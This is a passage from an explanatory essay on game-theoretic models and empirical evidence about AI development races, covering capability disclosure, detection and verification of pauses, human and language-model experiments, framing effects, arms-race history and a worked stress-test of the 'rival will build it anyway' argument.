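Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate both kinds of news. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build long-range missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that race. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were behind in a close race and led Eisenhower to speed up their satellite program.

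The missile case supports the model less well after 1961. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the buildup came after it learned it was ahead. The case does show that boasting differs from disclosure, since a state that wants to discourage a rival has reason to exaggerate.

### The loser's part in the danger

The original model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real races involve tests and early versions, and a company that comes second may still release something dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making the overall level a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels.

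Suppose that µ and e are both 1, there is no luck, and the teams don't know any capabilities. If only the winner's precautions count, each team chooses a safety level of 50%. If both teams' precautions count equally, each chooses 25%, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each team's caution now adds only half as much to the safety of its own AI, and with e at 1, the team sees no benefit in making its rival's AI safer.

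When e is below 1, a weak team has some reason to be careful even if it expects to lose, because it would rather have a rival's working AI than a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this effect is smaller than the loss of caution among stronger teams. They suggest that, if losers can cause disasters too, policymakers pay more attention to the most capable developers, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

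In a post about the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI labs were publishing their results while still investing in safety, which the original model doesn't predict. They warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own, and urge people to test its assumptions against real races.

### When the laggard gambles

In the first row of the decisiveness table, a known gap is more dangerous than a tie. The laggard lowers its safety level to 78% and still wins more than a third of the time. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when a gap is more dangerous than a tie in a race between states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better.

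If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't cut corners on safety unless it catches up, so a narrowing gap increases the shared danger. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, the laggard will cut corners while still behind for a chance of winning, and the shared danger falls if it catches up.

A simpler calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it gambles by deploying now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 40% chance of losing anyway. Score winning as 0, a disaster as −1 and losing as −e. Waiting then scores −e and gambling scores −0.2 − 0.4e on average, so the laggard gambles if e is above one third. If its chance of winning were only 10%, with the same risk of disaster, it would gamble only if e were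 above two thirds. A laggard that catches up may be able to win without gambling.

Telling a capable and hostile laggard exactly how far behind it is could therefore be dangerous, unless the leader also offers it something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The states need to know something about the gap between them to judge whether such a pact is worthwhile.

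Sharing safety research could also backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if rivals are avoiding the riskiest technologies, making those technologies somewhat safer may lead the rivals to deploy them, which can cancel the benefit or increase the danger.

### Seeing a rival stop

A company can know how capable its rival was last month without knowing whether the rival is still developing AI. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies what happens when firms know whether their rival is still developing. In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until one stops for good, and the danger depends on the more advanced firm.

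By continuing for a moment longer, a firm raises all its future profits by a small percentage and risks losing them all. Fudenberg and Koh compare the rate at which profits grow with the rate at which disaster threatens. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, these rates give two bounds on how far the technology can go:

- The technology always advances at least to the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line.
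- It never advances beyond the point where a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped level with it.

A firm that stops at the upper bound knows that its rival will follow.

In one example, a firm's progress makes the prize grow at 30% a year. A firm that is level with its rival also increases its share of the prize, which adds another 50% a year. The rate of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. The lower bound is then about 1.9 years of development. The upper bound is about 3.5 years, when the rate of disaster reaches 80% a year.

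Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which firms like these stop together at the upper bound. By then, there is a 78% chance that disaster has happened. Stopping at the lower bound would reduce that to about 44%. Perfect observation therefore limits the race but doesn't make it safe, partly because the firms care only about their own profits.

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. Until then, the rival keeps advancing, which takes profits from the firm that stopped and keeps both in danger. In another of their examples, progress raises a firm's own profits at 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 25%, the firms discount future profits at 10%, and disaster strikes after a year on average while either firm continues. For each unit of current yearly profit, the possible futures have these values:

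| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| It stops and the rival never does | 0.74 |
| Both stop now | 10 |

Stopping alone is a small sacrifice for a chance at a large gain. If a firm is sure that its rival will stop after seeing it stop, stopping is worthwhile as long as the rival's average delay is less than 15 years. If the delay is longer, both racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. When the rate of disaster is 60% a year instead of 100%, the limit falls to 7 years because racing is then less dangerous.

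When detection is faster than this limit, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. Each would still prefer to stop second, because the second firm gains ground before it learns that the first has stopped. This can carry the technology past the upper bound, but under fairly mild conditions the average overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

### Why faster detection can make things worse

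Those results assume that each firm trusts the other to respond. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm might face a rival that will never stop. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational and so would stop under the right conditions. Rational firms can stop in two ways, which require different amounts of trust.

Two rivals can agree to stop at the same time, but each is then tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection reduces the downside of waiting, because the proof arrives sooner, so the rivals need more trust in each other to stop together.

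One firm can instead stop first and hope the other follows. Faster detection makes this less risky because a rational rival follows sooner, so the first firm needs less trust to stop. In the same example, with disaster arriving after a year on average, the paper's formulas give these thresholds for the trust needed.

| Average time to detect a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
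|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 3 months | 29% | 6% |

When stopping together requires less trust than stopping first, as in the top row, there are three zones:

- **Low trust:** every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- **Medium trust:** rational firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and both are equilibria.
- **High trust:** stopping first can be worthwhile, which limits the chance that two rational firms race forever.

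Suppose trust is about 8%. If detection takes three years on average, the firms are in the medium zone and can stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof becomes too tempting and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the firms may once again stop.

This recovery is only partial. At three months, the model still allows up to a 56% chance that two rational firms race forever. If trust were 50% instead of 8%, that limit would be below 1%.

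Faster detection does harm only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. Reducing the rate of disaster to 60% a year moves that range to between 34% and 42%, so the problem can also affect rivals who aren't bitter enemies. A large improvement in detection is less likely to cause harm than a small one.

Fudenberg and Koh point out that their upper bound no longer holds if a firm can restart after stopping. A rival therefore needs to see both that the firm has stopped and that the stop would be hard to reverse.

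In their later model of pacing, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden internal capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival sees it. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag between building a system and deploying it is short enough. This supports letting outside evaluators see systems that companies haven't yet released.

### What should rivals be able to see?

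The original model gives a reason to be careful about publishing how close two hostile rivals are, but the models of stopping and pacing give reasons to make it easy to see whether a rival has kept its promises. An inspector could in principle do both, by confirming that a company is within an agreed limit without telling its rivals how well its systems perform.

This separation isn't complete. If two companies are both known to be at the same limit, each knows they are roughly level. That knowledge helps while the agreement lasts, but it could make the race more dangerous if the agreement collapsed.

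Some tools can show that a rival is training a model while revealing much less about how good the model is. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a power meter outside the chips can detect the regular pattern of AI training in a data centre whose operator claims to be running only finished models. Over a long training run, the method catches most attempts at concealment within a day. The best concealment the researchers found escapes detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needs 93% more computing power to reach the same result.

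A day is short compared with the delays that matter in Fudenberg and Koh's example, but the figure applies only to data centres a country has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites, such as underwater data centres with strong security, or training spread across many small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research and treats covert projects as a separate problem.

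In the model, a rival whose secret project nobody can find is much like a rival that never stops. Better meters in declared data centres would shorten the average delay but do little to raise trust. A shorter delay with little added trust is the wrong combination for rivals in the harmful range, so finding hidden sites might help more than detecting violations at known sites a few days sooner.

How quickly a violation must be detected may also change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance, and that this time shrinks as computing power grows. Suppose a hidden project would need 12 months to get past the frozen frontier, and the computing power available to it doubles every year. After one year it would need 6 months, and after two years only 3. If detection and response together take 4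 months, the agreement is no longer safe after about a year and seven months. The paper applies its test to Plan A, a proposal for a verified five-year pause.

Whether to publish capabilities depends most on how much a company gains by cutting corners. Someone could estimate this from how many weeks a developer saves by skipping a given set of safety tests, and how often a lead of that length has decided who stays ahead. In Gan's model, even a year's lead gives a lab only a 55% chance of commercial leadership. If that is right, and skipping tests saves only weeks, companies probably gain too little from cutting corners for publishing capabilities to be more dangerous than secrecy. But if a lead of a few weeks could let one company's AI improve itself until rivals can't catch up, publishing capabilities could be very dangerous.

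The danger of a race depends both on how decisive a lead would be and on how decisive developers believe it would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous, because developers who believe a small lead will decide the outcome have more reason to cut corners. A company that publishes its latest results may reassure its rivals about the size of the gap, but if it also claims that the finish is near, it may alarm them into trying to close it.

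## Do people, firms and states behave as these games predict?

Whether believing the finish is near makes a race more dangerous depends on how people act on that belief. Most of the models so far assume that players work out their best move from their payoffs and what they expect their rivals to do. Researchers can test this assumption by having people play a game for money, because the researchers then know how much each outcome pays.

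The researchers also choose those payoffs, so even if people played a prisoner's dilemma exactly as theory predicts, we wouldn't know whether the United States and China are in one. Finding out requires evidence about what governments and companies want and how dangerous AI is.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, July 2026). In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round.

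The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to betray the other player in the final round. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and half that for someone who had chosen it in half the rounds.

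The race had an expected length of nine rounds. If each player made the same choice throughout, the rules imply these average earnings:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Game | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

When the risk is 60%, a player limited to these two plans should choose Safe only if they think the rival is at least 68% likely to choose it too. When the risk is 90%, a 3% likelihood is enough. If greater danger makes players more careful, Safe should be much more common in the 90% group.

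The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe at nearly the same rate in both groups, 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. At that rate, a winner in the 90% group had about an even chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison and predicted a difference.

Some of the Unsafe choices made sense even at 90% risk. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, choosing Unsafe once wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. That is worth about 99, compared with 59 for a tie. A careful player might therefore choose Unsafe occasionally, but should still do so less often as the risk rises.

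The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. This is weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the researchers recruited that group later and from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically clear when the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

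The rival's last move better predicted what a player would do. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after the rival had chosen Safe. This fits the assumption, behind Skyrms's trigger strategy, that players respond to their rivals' moves. Part of the link may exist because some pairs were more reckless than others from the start. In an analysis that allows for this, if the player had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high when the rival had chosen Unsafe as when the rival had chosen Safe, and the result falls just short of statistical significance.

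The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That result is statistically significant only when the analysis also includes the player's first choice. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they didn't plan these analyses in advance and that the results don't establish cause.

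Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have acted without one. The setback harmed only the winner, whereas most models of an AI race include a catastrophe that harms everyone. It resembles the private liability that Tan proposes in this respect, but a much larger penalty made no visible difference in this experiment. People's choices over a few pounds in an online game may not be a good guide to how a government would respond.

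### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average, which suggests that it mostly chose Safe when the maximum risk was 60%. For a player who expects its opponent to think the same way, the best plan in the table is to race in the deadlock and hold back in the two stag hunts. The model's choices were close to that plan, and its opponent was the same model.

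In an evolutionary version of the game, players tend to copy strategies that earn more. At its main setting, the predicted Unsafe rates are 99%, 98% and 2% as the maximum risk rises. People's behaviour changed far less. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the human pattern better, but mainly by adding a lot of noise, with some random choices and players who respond much less to success. At the setting that fits best, a player who compares two strategies adopts one that earns 50 units more only about 62% of the time.

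GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the opponent's last move accounted for only 7% of the information that helped predict the model's choices, compared with 48% for people. Someone who used the model to predict how a company would respond to a rival's restraint could therefore get that response wrong, even if the model's average was accurate.

Instructions also had a very large effect. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the race, were almost unrelated to how often they chose Unsafe. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the description of the executive as an instruction to the model, and don't take the result as evidence of a stable preference.

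A model can also make a legal move without keeping track of the race. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. This test covered only Qwen, so it doesn't show that the seven larger models were confused.

The researchers then replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the same game through different stories. The choices varied between stories when P meant Safe, in one case by 34 percentage points, but not when Q meant Safe. The game's payoffs cannot explain this difference. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) urges researchers to run such checks before treating a model's choices as evidence about society. Its tests include plain,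 moral and risk-focused descriptions of the same prisoner's dilemma.

### What the players think they are playing

Wording affects people too. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) gave American students a choice between cooperating and defecting. According to *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game*, the students were more than twice as likely to cooperate when the researchers called the game the "community game" as when they called it the "Wall Street game". The payoffs were the same, so the experiment tests whether payoffs alone predict behaviour.

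In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) review decades of experiments and note that many people cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. They can explain this by supposing that people care about what others receive as well as their own earnings. But a game's name doesn't change what anyone earns, so to explain its effect, game theory has to allow the description itself to change what players want or expect.

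The name of a game seems to influence players more by changing what they expect of each other than by making them want to be kind. *Investigating Dishonesty* describes experiments in which the name's effect disappeared when the players moved one after the other, so that the second player knew what the first had done. If the word "community" simply made people want to be kind, it should still have affected the second player.

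This helps identify the game participants are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a change in what people expect their partner to do shouldn't change their own move. If it does, some participants must prefer to cooperate with a partner who cooperates. The money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but those participants have the preferences of a stag hunt.

Leaving out a game's name doesn't remove the problem. In *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Eriksson and Strimling (2014) asked people to imagine that four players each had 100 units and could put some into a pot that would be doubled and split equally among them. People who read about "The Teamwork Game" said they would contribute 57 units on average, while those who read about "The Paying Taxes Game" said 41.

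The researchers did not name the game for another group, and asked them afterwards what it reminded them of. Those who thought of teamwork had offered 56 and the rest 45, so players apparently supplied their own names for the game. Among people who expected the same contributions from others, thinking of teamwork made little difference to their offers, which again suggests that expectations matter most. The money in these two studies was imaginary, but Eriksson and Strimling also ran a version that paid some participants real money.

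This gives some support to the worry that calling AI development a race makes it more like one. A minister who knows no game theory may still think of the Moon landing or the Manhattan Project and expect a rival to race. In a stag hunt, that expectation alone could lead the minister to race too.

Friendlier language does not always increase cooperation. Eriksson and Strimling describe an experiment in which the word "community" raised contributions in Switzerland but lowered them in Germany, where the word has worse associations. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) found that when some players moved first, contributions were higher in a "Wall Street" game than in a "Community" game. The effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected. *Accounting for Preferences and Beliefs in Social Framing Effects* found mixed effects from framing, although both preferences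 and expectations predicted cooperation.

Talk of losing may matter as well as talk of racing. Deutchman and Sullivan (2018), in *The Dark Triad and framing effects predict selfish behavior*, gave 1,400 people a hypothetical prisoner's dilemma and described the results either as gains or as losses. People betrayed their partner more often when the results were described as losses. They also did so more often when the partner was an "other player" and the choices were A and B than when the partner was a "friend" whom they could betray. Those last two versions differed in several ways, including the kind of reward, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

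### Higher stakes and a known last round

All of these games involve little or no money, and leaders might behave more selfishly when much more is at stake. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White, 2003) provides a partial test. It studied contestants on the American television show *Friend or Foe*, who each chose once whether to share their winnings or try to take everything. Almost half chose to share, and the proportion didn't change as the stakes rose from $200 to more than $10,000.

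The show was in one respect less harsh than a true prisoner's dilemma, because a contestant whose partner tried to take everything got nothing whichever choice they made. P therefore equalled S, and sharing carried no extra loss. A government that fears conquest if it pauses alone does expect such a loss. The show is therefore more useful for answering the objection about small stakes than for predicting what states would do.

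Experiments have also tested the prediction that a known last round makes cooperation fail from the start. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* summarises two experiments in which it didn't. Among players who kept the same partner for ten rounds, 50% to 60% cooperated at first, compared with 20% to 30% of those who met a new partner each round. But cooperation in the first group then fell to around 20% in the final rounds.

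People evidently don't reason all the way back from the last round, but they do respond as it approaches. An agreement to hold back on AI might therefore last longer than the theory predicts but still collapse when both sides think the finish is close. If the danger is greatest near the finish, the extra years of restraint may be useful mainly for the safety work they allow.

### Drug companies and disk drives

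Companies employ specialists to make their decisions and have much more money at stake than students. Patent-race models predict that companies will adjust their spending in response to what their rivals do. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson tested this in *Racing to Invest?* (1994), using records of individual research programmes inside ten large drug companies.

Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak connection between rival drug companies' research spending once they allowed for changes that affected everyone in a field, such as a new scientific opportunity. If the companies had been racing for the same drug, each one's spending should have depended on its rivals'. Companies differed in what they were good at, and they changed their research budgets slowly. A company also tended to do better when its rivals' research was going well, which suggests that it could learn from them. That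 is hard to reconcile with a race for a single indivisible prize, in which a rival's success should leave less to win.

Josh Lerner found more evidence of racing in the disk drive industry. For *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), he followed manufacturers from 1971 to 1988 and measured their position by how much data their drives could store in a given space. Companies behind the leader were more likely to improve their drives than the leader was.

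Lerner's result contradicts the models in which the follower gives up or eases off. It fits better with Vickers's model of a series of patents, where a company that is behind can gain more from the next improvement than the leader can. Disk drives had no final version, and a company that lost one generation could still win another. A leader also gained less from introducing a new generation early, because the new drives would replace its own profitable products.

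The evidence from the two industries therefore conflicts on whether companies race, but neither industry looks much like a race to a fixed line for one prize. AI companies might resemble either of them. They learn from each other's releases, as drug companies learned from each other's research, and followers keep trying to catch up, as disk drive makers did. But a disk drive maker that fell behind could lose only its business. We can't infer from these studies how a company would act if it thought its rival's product might kill everyone, or that the winner could shut down all its competitors for good.

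### Which game were the arms races?

Asking decision-makers how they rank the four outcomes provides evidence about the payoffs themselves. The psychologist Scott Plous did this for the nuclear arms race, in surveys that included members of the US Senate. The senators who responded generally thought the best outcome for the United States was for both sides to disarm, but that the Soviet Union would most like to arm while the United States disarmed.

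Two sides may both have the preferences of a stag hunt, yet each may believe that the other has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Plous called this a perceptual dilemma in *The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?* (1993). Each side arms because it expects the other to arm, and each takes the other's weapons as proof that it was right. A historian who saw only the weapons programmes couldn't tell this apart from a true prisoner's dilemma.

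The respondents may have given answers that made them look good. A senator has good reason to tell a researcher that America wants peace, and choosing mutual disarmament on a questionnaire is much easier than voting for it. Still, a survey of this kind addresses a question that the laboratory studies cannot. Asking officials in Washington and Beijing the same questions about AI could help show whether assurance would be enough for a joint pause.

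In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson compared historical arms races and concluded that no single game fitted them all. Some resembled a prisoner's dilemma. In others, as in deadlock, at least one government preferred continuing the race to mutual restraint, so no agreement to hold back would have benefited both sides.

This method has a weakness too, because historians have to infer what a government wanted partly from what it did. A government that kept building weapons could have either wanted superiority or feared being left behind. Tan's evidence that the AI race is already under way has the same weakness.

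### The quarrel over formal theory

By the 1990s, political scientists had built many formal models of war and deterrence. In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999), Stephen Walt argued that they had learned less about security from this work than its prestige suggested. He judged theories by their logical precision, originality and support from evidence. Formal models did well on precision, he thought, but they often restated familiar ideas, and modelers too rarely tested them carefully against real cases.

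Several scholars replied in the same journal later that year. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow argued that logical consistency has to come first, because nobody can properly test an argument that contradicts itself. Robert Powell defended modelling as a process in which models and evidence gradually correct each other. He thought it unfair to judge one model alone, since its failures may lead to a better one.

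Both sides have a point about AI. Consistency matters because people often argue both that a rival will never stop and that a threat would make it stop, without explaining what the threat changes. But most formal models of AI races are recent, and researchers have had little time to correct them using evidence. Walt's complaint resembles Northcott and Alexandrova's about the prisoner's dilemma, and it is stronger for AI because the technology's most important outcomes haven't happened yet.

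### Playing out an AI race

Nobody can observe a race to superintelligence from start to finish, so some researchers ask people to act one out. In the role-play exercise Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies and make decisions as the technology advances over several imagined years. Unlike players in a 2x2 game, they can negotiate, change their plans and respond to a crisis.

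*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. It reports that racing was often destabilising, and that players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. It also reports that cybersecurity was very important and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

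A simple payoff table leaves out most of this, such as a team that signs an agreement and then worries about theft, or a company whose interests diverge from its government's. Role-play is a good way to find such omissions. A modeller can then add the missing details to a game and see whether the conclusion changes.

The exercise is much weaker evidence about how likely each outcome is. Facilitators noticed these patterns without a comparison group that played under different conditions. The designers also had to decide how fast AI improves, how much safety work helps and what happens to a team that neglects it, so if careless racing ends in disaster, the players may have learned mainly what the designers believed.

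Exercises may produce different results because their scenarios differ. In those Abecassis described, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects, while players in Intelligence Rising repeatedly reached agreements. One scenario may have made sabotage easier, or the players themselves may have differed. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same scenario with similar players and changing one rule at a time, such as how long a lead lasts or whether a team can see its rival's progress.

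## How can an argument built on a toy game be stress-tested?

One can also test an argument on paper by changing one rule of the game at a time. For example, one of the most common arguments for racing is that "the rival will build it anyway, so we should race."

### Writing the game down

Suppose the players are the United States and China. Each can race or hold back, and each chooses once without seeing the other's choice. A joint pause is worth 0, winning safely (W) is worth 10, losing to a safe rival (L) is worth −10, and the damage from a catastrophe (D) is 100. The United States has a 70% chance of winning a race. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race and 15% if China builds alone, because it is in less of a hurry. These numbers are illustrative.

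If China is certain to build, the American payoffs are:

- **Racing:** 0.8 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) − 0.2 × 100 = −16.8
- **Holding back:** 0.85 × (−10) − 0.15 × 100 = −23.5

This version of the argument is strong because someone can accept that racing adds danger and that extinction is far worse than defeat, and still find racing the better choice.

The next step is to find the inequality that decides the matter. Let q be the chance of winning, p₂ the danger with two racers and p₁ the danger with one. Against a rival that is certain to build, racing is better when

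q(1 − p₂)(W − L) > (p₂ − p₁)(D + L).

The left side is what a chance of winning is worth, here 11.2. The right side, here 4.5, is the danger that racing adds, multiplied by how much worse a catastrophe is than losing. The added danger matters much more than the total danger, so replying that AI is very dangerous mostly misses the argument's weak point.

The word "anyway" adds a separate premise, that China would build even if the United States held back. If the probability of that is r, holding back is worth −23.5r, which is better than −16.8 when r is below about 71%. The argument therefore requires high confidence that China would build, but not certainty.

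### Whose beliefs go into it?

The American inequality should use American estimates, but r depends on what China's leaders believe. Suppose they had the same values and saw the same 15% danger in building alone. Their expected value from building alone would be 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than a joint pause. They would build only if they expected the United States to race.

If both sides accept the numbers in the argument, the game is a stag hunt, and "the rival will build it anyway" is false unless the rival distrusts us. To defend the premise, someone has to say how China's leaders differ. For example, the leaders might put the danger below about 9%, or value winning much more highly. A survey like the one Plous gave to American senators could provide evidence for or against such claims.

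### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows what happens when one of the original assumptions changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Racing | Holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.8 | −23.5 | Race |
| Two racers have a 30% chance of catastrophe | −27.2 | −23.5 | Hold back |
| The United States has a 20% chance of winning | −24.8 | −23.5 | Hold back |
| China is 60% likely to build if the United States holds back | −16.8 | −14.1 | Hold back |
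| Losing to a safe rival is worth 5 | −13.2 | −10.8 | Hold back |
| A catastrophe costs 20 | −0.8 | −11.5 | Race |

The fifth row covers the finish line and the prize. Losing does less harm to the runner-up if it can catch up or gets a share of the prize. What rivals know about each other can also raise or lower the added danger.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss a combination that matters. If two racers have a 23% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth −19.9, which is still better than holding back. If China is only 80% likely to build, holding back is worth −18.8, which is still worse than the original −16.8 for racing. But if both are true, holding back is better.

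A computer can check thousands of combinations by drawing each number at random from a plausible range. The draws need to account for links between the numbers, since AI that is hard to control in an American project will probably be hard to control in a Chinese one too. The share of draws in which racing comes out ahead also depends on the ranges chosen, so it isn't the probability that racing is right.

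### Adding what the game leaves out

**Adding players** can strengthen the case for racing. Suppose that if the United States and China both hold back, there is a 50% chance that a third developer builds equally dangerous AI, with the same results for the United States as if China had built it. Holding back would then be worthwhile for the United States only if China were less than 43% likely to build, rather than less than 71%.

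**A state contains several decision-makers**, and r depends on how their decisions combine. If a Chinese project needs the consent of three bodies, each independently 90% likely to agree, it goes ahead 73% of the time, which is barely enough for the argument to hold. A fourth body would lower that to 66%. But if either of two labs could go ahead alone, and each independently had a 50% chance of doing so, the figure would be 75%.

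The "we" in the argument is just as vague. Grace complains that people who ask what "we" should do often mean the United States, the AI safety community or themselves, without saying which. If fear of China is all that prevents the United States from slowing down, China is very well placed to propose a joint slowdown. Someone able to raise this with Chinese officials has an option that isn't among the moves the game gives the United States.

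**Playing the game can change its payoffs.** If years of racing make China so hostile that losing to it is worth −30 rather than −10, racing is worth −21.6. Racing is still better than holding back if China is certain to build, but not if the chance that China builds is below 92%.

**New moves** weaken the argument most, because racing and stopping alone were never the only choices. The United States could offer to stop if China verifiably stops, and keep racing until it does. If the offer has no downside and a 10% chance of success, it is worth −15.1, which is better than racing without making it. In practice it might have a downside, since a country that races while it negotiates can look insincere. Even so, "they will build it anyway" is a reason not to stop alone, though people often treat it as a reason not to negotiate.

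Pacing is another possible move. An Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Suppose using part of that lead for safety lowers the chance of winning from 70% to 60% and the danger from 20% to 15%. Pacing is then worth −13.3, even though China is certain to build. Pacing beats racing as long as it brings the danger below about 18%. But Chinese companies have sometimes followed American releases within months, so the usable lead may be smaller than the computing gap suggests.

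### Sharing safety work

Grace tested another move in a spreadsheet. Each player divides its effort between safety and capability, and part of one side's safety work also makes the other side's AI safer. She chose one case because it sounds like a reason to race:

- Unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.
- The rival is racing, and puts nothing into safety.
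- Moving from no safety work to full safety work lowers your chance of being first from 50% to zero.
- You would use safe AI well, but the rival has a 5% chance of wasting almost all of its potential.
- Half of your safety work carries over to the rival.

The best choice in the spreadsheet is still to put everything into safety. A simplified calculation shows why, with the best future worth 100 and extinction worth 0. If both sides race and do no safety work, each wins half the time, and the expected value is about 84. If you put everything into safety, the rival always wins, but your work halves the risk, and the expected value is about 88.

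The number most likely to reverse this conclusion is the value of a safe victory by the rival, which is about 95 in Grace's case. Suppose your chance of winning falls in proportion to the effort you put into safety. Putting everything into safety is then best only if the rival's safe victory is worth at least 94. If it is worth less than 78, all-out racing is best, and between 78 and 94 a mixture is best. Grace's case is therefore a good answer to someone who thinks a racing rival always makes racing the right choice, but it won't persuade someone who thinks China would waste a third of the future's value even if its AI were safe.

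### Changing the type of model

All these tests assume that players work out which choice is best for them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces that assumption with imitation. Teams compete in pairs in a race much like the one in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where skipping safety makes a team faster but risks a ruinous setback. Teams tend to copy others that earn more, so a strategy can spread without anyone calculating that it is best.

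The most profitable strategies depend on how long the race is. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Suppose skipping safety makes a team s times as fast. Two careful teams do better than two careless ones if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. But careful behaviour is more likely to spread than careless behaviour only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless team always reaches the prize before a careful one.

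When s is 1.5, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. The payoffs also show which 2x2 game the teams are in.

| Chance of a setback | Game | What tends to spread | What would earn the teams more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Carelessness | Care |
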